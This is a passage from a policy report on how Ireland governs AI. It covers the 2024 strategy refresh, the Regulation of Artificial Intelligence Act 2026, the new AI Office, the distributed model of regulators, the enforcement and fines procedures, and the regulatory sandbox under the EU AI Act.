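The department's AI tool used only information published on the immigration service's website and made no decisions based on personal data, according to the Irish Examiner's *Department of Justice criticised for using AI to manage immigration status*. Jim O'Callaghan, the justice minister, added that staff could take over more complex questions. The interim guidelines list chatbots as an example of low-risk AI, which supports part of the department's defence. But they also call it "essential" to evaluate any purchased system for accuracy and bias before use. An asylum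 seeker who gets the wrong deadline from a chatbot could be harmed even if the chatbot makes no decisions about their case. If the ICCL is right that the chatbots were running in January 2025, the minister's assurance to the Dáil was wrong.

This came to light only after a campaign group requested the information. Even then, the department refused to name one chatbot's vendor because the information was "commercially sensitive", according to the Irish Examiner's *Civil liberties groups caution against public bodies using AI*. The Data Protection Commission can investigate how a public body handles personal data, but that does not help when a chatbot gives bad general advice without using any. As a broader check, the parliamentary committee on AI has recommended that every public body using AI publish an annual report on the benefits, disadvantages and any inequalities it finds, according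 to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*.

The stakes are much higher when AI affects people's entitlements. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, a state body, reminded the committee of the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which tax authorities used citizenship as a risk factor in a fraud detection system and harmed tens of thousands of people. Ireland's rule that a human must make the final decision would help only partly there, because a biased list of suspects can mislead the official who reads it.

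### The AI Advisory Council

The interim guidelines refer officials to the AI Advisory Council for expert help with high-risk uses. A junior minister set up the Council in late 2023, and it first met in January 2024, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The government describes its members as independent experts. Scanlon chairs it, and the Irish government's *Building Blocks of Responsible AI in Public Institutions* identifies Leavy as a member. Both had served on the working group, so they bring continuity but may also have to advise on rules they helped to write.

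The Council advises the government on emerging issues in AI, and the government has asked it to examine AI's effects on work. Its role also includes building public confidence in trustworthy AI. By October 2024 its members had taken part in "hundreds" of events, interviews and other engagements, according to *Ireland's National AI Strategy* (2024), the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's refresh of the 2021 strategy.

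There are two reasons to question the Council's independence. The Department that provides its secretariat is also responsible for getting businesses to adopt AI, and public bodies that want the Council's advice have to contact a unit there. The Council's public role also involves a tension between informing people about AI and promoting it, as the ambassador's did. The word "trustworthy" in its mandate partly addresses this because it leaves members free to warn people about systems that do not deserve their trust.

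The Council has limited power over public bodies. The interim guidelines do not require them to get the Council's approval for high-risk systems, follow its advice or publish that advice.

### The 2024 refresh

The government released the refresh in November 2024. It is 31 pages long, less than half the length of the 2021 strategy, and has seven strands instead of eight. It dropped the strand on implementing the strategy. The number of actions in Strands 1 and 2 fell from thirteen to seven.

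| No. | Action | Bodies responsible | Change from 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Support the AI Advisory Council so that the government has independent expert advice | Enterprise; Taoiseach; others as appropriate | The Council takes over from the AI Ambassador |
| 1B | Raise awareness among the public and businesses of the safeguards for trustworthy AI, such as the AI Act and standards | Enterprise | New focus on safeguards rather than on AI itself |
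| 1C | Make AI literacy an integral part of the plan to 2028 for the national literacy, numeracy and digital literacy strategy | Education; others as appropriate | Broadly follows the action on public courses |
| 2A | Make Ireland a leader in implementing the AI Act effectively, including through the EU AI Board | Enterprise; other departments and competent authorities as appropriate | Replaces taking part in EU talks on the law |
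| 2B | Develop a campaign to tell small firms and multinationals what the Act and the standards mean for them | Enterprise; Enterprise Ireland; IDA Ireland | New |
| 2C | Implement the NSAI's standards roadmap | Enterprise; NSAI; Enterprise Ireland; IDA Ireland | Follows the action to publish it |
| 2D | Ensure that Ireland's voice is heard in international forums on AI governance | Foreign Affairs; Enterprise; Environment; Further and Higher Education | Continues earlier diplomacy, but no longer mentions human rights |

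The AI Act became the centre of strand 2, which strengthened the strand in one way because the Act has legal force. But the government was also promising less of its own. Two of the seven actions are mainly about publicity, and none of the seven has its own deadline or measure of success.

The refresh moved the regulatory sandbox to strand 3, on enterprise. The new action, 3H, is firmer than the old one because it commits public bodies to establishing a sandbox rather than investigating the idea. Its stated purposes are to foster innovation, give investors legal certainty and help regulators learn. They do not include protecting the public, although regulators may protect people better after learning from the sandbox.

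The refresh also dropped two other actions from strands 1 and 2 without replacing them: considering AI in the review of equality legislation, which was still unfinished in 2023, and helping businesses assess whether their own AI was trustworthy. The refresh does promote a self-assessment tool, the Grow Digital Portal, but it measures a firm's digital capability and suggests ways to become more efficient, so a recruitment company could score well without learning whether its CV-ranking program discriminates against women.

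Strand 4, on public services, now included an action to publish the full AI guidelines, which the government did within about six months of releasing the refresh. Under the same strand, the government also promised public servants a "safe space" to experiment with AI tools.

The OECD found that the strategy had no dedicated budget. Money for AI comes through individual departments, often through programmes that also cover other subjects. The refresh likewise gives no overall budget and no funding figure for any action in strands 1 and 2, though it mentions sums for particular programmes, such as €1.9 million a year for CeADAR's work as the national AI hub. The state's research funder did commit a substantial sum, €197 million, to AI research between 2018 and 2023. But without a budget for the actions on trust and governance, it is hard to tell how much effort the government planned or to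 hold it to account for doing too little.

### Evidence on public trust

The refresh credits Scanlon with an "invaluable role in building public trust in AI" but cites no survey showing that trust rose. Its figures measure activity, such as the number of people the #DiscussAI programme had reached.

Ireland's very low ranking in RED C's survey-based 2025 index suggests that the country was still far from strand 1's goal of strong public trust. But a single year's ranking cannot show whether trust rose or fell after July 2021, so it does not show that the strategy failed. Liam Herrick, the chief commissioner of the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, told the parliamentary committee that the public strongly wanted effective regulation. This is consistent with low trust, but Herrick was arguing for regulation at the time, so his statement is weaker evidence than a poll.

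Detecting an effect of the strategy would require surveys of comparable groups of people, using the same questions, before July 2021 and several times since. Even then, the strategy's influence would be hard to isolate, because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and gave many people their first direct experience of generative AI. Comparing Ireland with other EU countries would not fully solve the problem, as the AI Act applies to them too.

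Testing a single measure would be easier. For example, before starting the awareness campaign promised in action 1B, the Department could tell a random half of a survey sample that a human must make the final decision in high-risk public services, then ask everyone how much they trust those services to use AI. Comparing the two groups' answers would show whether knowing about that safeguard affects trust.

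## 2025 and 2026: regulators, the AI Office and the regulatory sandbox

In 2021 the government promised only to consider how Irish regulators might coordinate their work on digital matters. The EU AI Act then required every member state to name its competent authorities, the public bodies that supervise or enforce the Act, by 2 August 2025. These include market surveillance authorities, which check that companies and public bodies obey the rules, and notifying authorities, which approve and monitor notified bodies.

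On 4 March 2025 the Irish government chose a "distributed model" for supervising AI, which makes existing regulators responsible for AI in their own fields. Spain had created a single agency for this. The list of Irish regulators grew from eight bodies that March to 15 by September, according to *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing for members of the Oireachtas (Lynch and Davis, 2026).

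| Stage | Bodies added |
|---|---|
| Government decision, March 2025 | Central Bank of Ireland; Data Protection Commission; Health Products Regulatory Authority; Competition and Consumer Protection Commission; Health and Safety Authority; Commission for Communications Regulation; Marine Survey Office; Commission for Railway Regulation |
| Regulations, 29 July 2025 | Minister for Enterprise; Minister for Transport |
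| Department's list, September 2025 | Coimisiún na Meán (the media regulator); Commission for Regulation of Utilities; Health Service Executive (HSE); National Transport Authority; Workplace Relations Commission (WRC) |

Ireland named its first authorities four days before the deadline. Its rules on penalties were due the same day, but it introduced them almost a year late. The EU's bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, so they bound companies in Ireland for nearly 18 months before the state had a system for fining those that broke them.

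### Arguments over the distributed model

The government's main argument for the distributed model is that existing regulators know their sectors. The Health Products Regulatory Authority already supervises medical devices, so it has the medical knowledge to judge software that reads hospital scans. Companies also deal with a regulator they already know.

One argument against this model is that the 15 bodies differ greatly in capacity. The EU AI Act requires authorities to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights in depth. Such people are scarce, and the Central Bank can probably attract them more easily than the Commission for Railway Regulation. The Irish Times (2026) headlined its August editorial on the model "Ireland is spreading the burden widely".

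It can also be unclear which regulator is responsible. If a hospital uses a CV-ranking program that marks women down, the case could concern the WRC because it involves employment, the Data Protection Commission because it involves personal data, and the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission because it involves discrimination. Another difficulty is that the HSE runs public hospitals, so it could end up supervising AI in its own services.

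The argument from expertise is strongest for AI built into products that a regulator already inspects, and weaker for recruitment software and chatbots, which organisations in every sector use. For those, the model depends heavily on good coordination. Neither side has results to cite yet, because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027.

### How the Bill became law

The Department, renamed the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment in 2025, published an outline of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill on 4 February 2026. A parliamentary committee held four hearings on the outline and on a separate data bill between 4 February and 13 May. The government announced its approval of the full Bill on 17 June and published it on 19 June. The Dáil scheduled its first general debate on the Bill for 24 June. The committee had not published its report by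 23 June.

The President, Catherine Connolly, signed the Bill on 21 July, 32 days after its publication. The Oireachtas had passed it without amendment, which Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) calls "somewhat unusual". The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 (Commencement) Order 2026* (2026) brought almost all of the Act into operation on 31 July. On 5 August, the Offaly Independent's *Government announce Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026) reported the Bill's "approval and publication", repeating ministers' statements from June, although the Bill was already law.

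Niamh Smyth, the junior minister responsible for AI, told the Dáil that the Bill "neither adds to nor alters" the obligations on companies, according to the Anglo Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill* (2026). She was right, because those obligations come directly from EU law. But the Oireachtas still had to decide other matters, such as how independent the new AI Office should be and how heavily to fine public bodies. A month was a short time to examine the Bill's 139 sections, even after hearings on its outline.

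### The AI Office of Ireland

EU law did not require Ireland to create a national AI office. The government wanted one to coordinate its many regulators. The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026), "the Irish Act" from here on, names it Oifig IS na hÉireann and gives it these main tasks:

- coordinate the competent authorities, support their joint investigations and run a forum where they share information
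- help them get technical and legal expertise
- promote AI innovation and literacy, and make the public more aware of AI and of people's rights under the EU AI Act
- act as Ireland's single point of contact on the EU AI Act
- keep a register of serious incidents, prohibited practices and certain systems used in critical infrastructure
- set up regulatory sandboxes
- assign the independent adjudicators who decide on most fines.

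The Office is mainly a coordinator, while the market surveillance authorities employ the officers who inspect companies. By helping regulators with expertise, it could narrow the gap between large and small ones. Under section 61, people can complain about a breach of the EU AI Act either to a market surveillance authority or to the Office, so a rejected job applicant does not have to work out which regulator is responsible. None of the actions in the 2021 strategy offered a right to complain. However, EU law only requires authorities to take complaints into account in their supervision. It does not entitle complainants to compensation or a ruling on their case.

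The register may do less for public trust, because the Office must keep it "secure and accessible" but section 43 does not specify that the public can read it.

The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026) called the Office "a strong, independent institution". Foxxe Labs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026), a company's news summary, reports that the parliamentary committee on AI had asked on 9 June for an Office that was not part of a government department. The Irish Act formally meets that request, since it makes the Office a separate legal body that is "independent in the performance of its functions".

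The enterprise minister keeps considerable influence over the AI Office. The minister appoints the seven board members and chose the first ones without the open selection process that applies to their successors. The minister can also order the Office to comply with government policy on AI, except when it coordinates regulators or deals with fines. Such an order could cover the Office's public awareness work, so a minister whose department promotes AI to businesses could influence what the Office tells the public about it. As a safeguard, the minister must lay every order before both houses of the Oireachtas, where members can object to it in public. The chief executive may not comment on the merits of government policy when appearing before a parliamentary committee, a common restriction on the heads of Irish state bodies.

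The government had appointed a chairwoman and board for the AI Office by 5 August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). The Irish Act sets no budget or staff numbers for the Office. The enterprise minister decides its funding each year with the consent of the minister for public expenditure, and the Office needs both ministers' agreement to hire staff. Its capacity to help 15 authorities therefore depends on yearly government decisions.

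### Inspections, notices and fines

Officers of the market surveillance authorities can enter business premises, by reasonable force if necessary, and seize products and records. They need the occupier's consent or a warrant to enter a home. They can also obtain AI products under a cover identity to test them for compliance. An authority can demand a provider's documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code.

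An officer who suspects a breach can serve a contravention notice requiring the company to fix the problem or withdraw the product. If a product is dangerous or a practice is banned, the officer can serve a prohibition notice, which can take effect on receipt. An appeal suspends the prohibition notice only if a court agrees. Ignoring either notice without a reasonable excuse is a crime, punishable by a fine or up to six months in prison.

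Fines under the EU AI Act take longer. Suppose that in 2028 the WRC, the likely authority for recruitment software, suspects that a company never checked its CV-ranking program for bias:

1. A WRC officer serves a notice on the company explaining the suspicion, and the company can reply.
2. If the reply does not convince the officer, he or she can refer the case to the AI Office with the WRC's consent. The Office assigns an adjudicator.
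3. The company has at least 30 working days to make written submissions. The adjudicator can demand evidence and, if the two sides still disagree about the facts, hold a hearing.
4. The adjudicator decides on the balance of probabilities whether the company broke the rules and, if so, sets the fine.
5. The WRC has 14 working days to adopt the finding. It can decline if it is not satisfied that there was a breach, and the case then ends.
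6. The company has 28 working days to appeal to the High Court. If it does not appeal, the WRC asks the court to confirm the finding. The fine takes effect only when the court has confirmed it.

These steps protect companies from arbitrary fines, but a well-funded company could use them to delay payment. The prohibition notice partly makes up for this because it can stop the harm while the case continues.

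A company that breaks one of the bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. For small firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures.

Public bodies can be fined up to €1 million, whereas the public service guidelines had set no penalty. But fines go to the Exchequer, so a fine on a department only moves money within the state. Officials may worry more about bad publicity, and the authorities can publish findings that the High Court has confirmed.

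The Central Bank and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission have separate procedures for fines. Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission had none when the Irish Act came into operation, because the commencement order left them out of the adjudication system, though they can still serve notices. Leaving out the Data Protection Commission is the more serious omission, because Ireland has made it responsible for high-risk AI in policing, migration and the courts. The minister has until December 2027, when the high-risk duties begin to apply, to bring both authorities into the system by a further order.

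Nine public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the Ombudsman and the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, can demand documents about high-risk systems in areas such as employment, welfare and policing. If the documents are not enough to establish whether a system has breached people's rights, the bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to test it. For example, the Commission could request a test of a welfare fraud program that appeared to single out foreign nationals. The authority must consider the request and reply with the action it proposes, but the Irish Act lets it decide whether to test the system.

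The European Commission, not Irish authorities, enforces the rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, although Smyth has described Ireland as home to many of the world's leading model providers. Naudé complained in 2021 that the strategy almost ignored the largest technology companies, and Ireland now has little role in regulating their most powerful models.

### The postponed EU timetable

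The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law and make Europe more competitive. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed a text on 7 May 2026, and the Parliament approved it on 16 June. The amendments postponed several duties, stopped the high-risk rules from applying directly to AI in machinery, and banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

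| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in the eight listed areas, such as recruitment (originally August 2026) |
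| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The delay gives Irish regulators more time to hire and train staff. It also gives employers 16 more months to use CV-ranking programs that nobody has had to assess under the AI Act. Job applicants still have the protection of equality and data protection law, but they may find it hard to prove discrimination without the records that the AI Act will eventually require.

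### The regulatory sandbox

Ireland took five years to go from considering a sandbox to creating a legal power to set one up. In the 2021 strategy, the government promised to investigate the idea. NSAI was watching an EU pilot in 2023, and under action 3H of the 2024 refresh, the government promised to establish a sandbox. Section 46 of the Irish Act now provides that the AI Office "may" set up one or more. The enterprise minister can make regulations on how firms in a sandbox are selected and monitored.

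The word "may" is weaker than both the promise in action 3H and EU law, which requires every member state to have at least one sandbox operating. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, and Lynch and Davis still give that date in their commentary on the Bill. But their timetable, which includes the amendments the European Parliament approved, lists 2 December 2027 for the sandbox rules. If that date holds, Ireland has another year to open one.

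The EU AI Act sets out how a sandbox should work. A start-up developing a CV-ranking program, for example, would apply for a place and get an answer within three months. Small firms normally pay nothing. The start-up and the authority would then agree on a plan covering what to test, for how long and under what conditions. Officials would advise the start-up on risks such as bias against women. It could also try the program on real applicants if the plan included safeguards for them. At the end, the authority would write a report that the start-up could use as evidence in its conformity assessment.

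The main legal benefit for the start-up is that authorities cannot fine it for breaching the AI Act during the test if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The start-up remains liable for any damage it causes, so an applicant harmed by the program could still sue. The authority can suspend or end the test if a serious risk cannot be reduced. The start-up must still meet all the usual requirements before it sells the program.

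Data protection law also still applies, and the AI Office must involve the Data Protection Commission whenever a sandbox uses personal data. Firms can reuse personal data collected for another purpose only if their system serves a substantial public interest, in areas such as health or transport safety. A tool for spotting cancer in scans might qualify, but a commercial program for ranking CVs almost certainly would not.

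Some firms may not need the sandbox, because a provider can ask a market surveillance authority for permission to test a high-risk system in real conditions outside it. The test can last up to six months, with one possible extension. If the authority refuses permission, the provider can ask for an independent review, but the reviewer can only recommend that the authority reconsider.

Smyth told the Dáil that the sandbox would support start-ups and other small firms. The outline of the Bill let the Office give them priority, but Lynch and Davis point out that section 46 does not. The omission may not matter much in law because the EU AI Act itself requires priority access for small firms.

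These rules give the public some protection, although this was not among the stated purposes of action 3H. They are less certain to build trust, because under the EU AI Act the public can read the final report on a test only if both the firm and the authority agree to publish it. A firm whose program turned out to be biased would have little reason to agree.

### A new strategy to 2030

The government has updated its strategy since the 2024 refresh. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Digital and AI Strategy* page lists the new version as "Digital Ireland – Connecting our People, Securing our Future", which runs to 2030 and covers AI and wider digital policy.

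The Department's summary of the new strategy emphasises innovation, competitiveness and better public services. It continues the theme of strand 2 by linking Ireland's role in enforcing digital regulation to the aim of making the country an EU "digital regulatory hub". It does not mention public trust, the subject of strand 1. On the same page, trust appears only in the descriptions of the 2024 refresh and the AI Advisory Council. The summary is short, so this is weak evidence that the government has dropped the goal, but it suggests that trust has become less prominent.

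Some work in both strands no longer depends on a strategy. The Irish Act requires the AI Office to coordinate regulators, promote AI literacy and raise public awareness of people's rights. A future government could leave these tasks out of its next strategy, but it would need new legislation to remove them from the Office.
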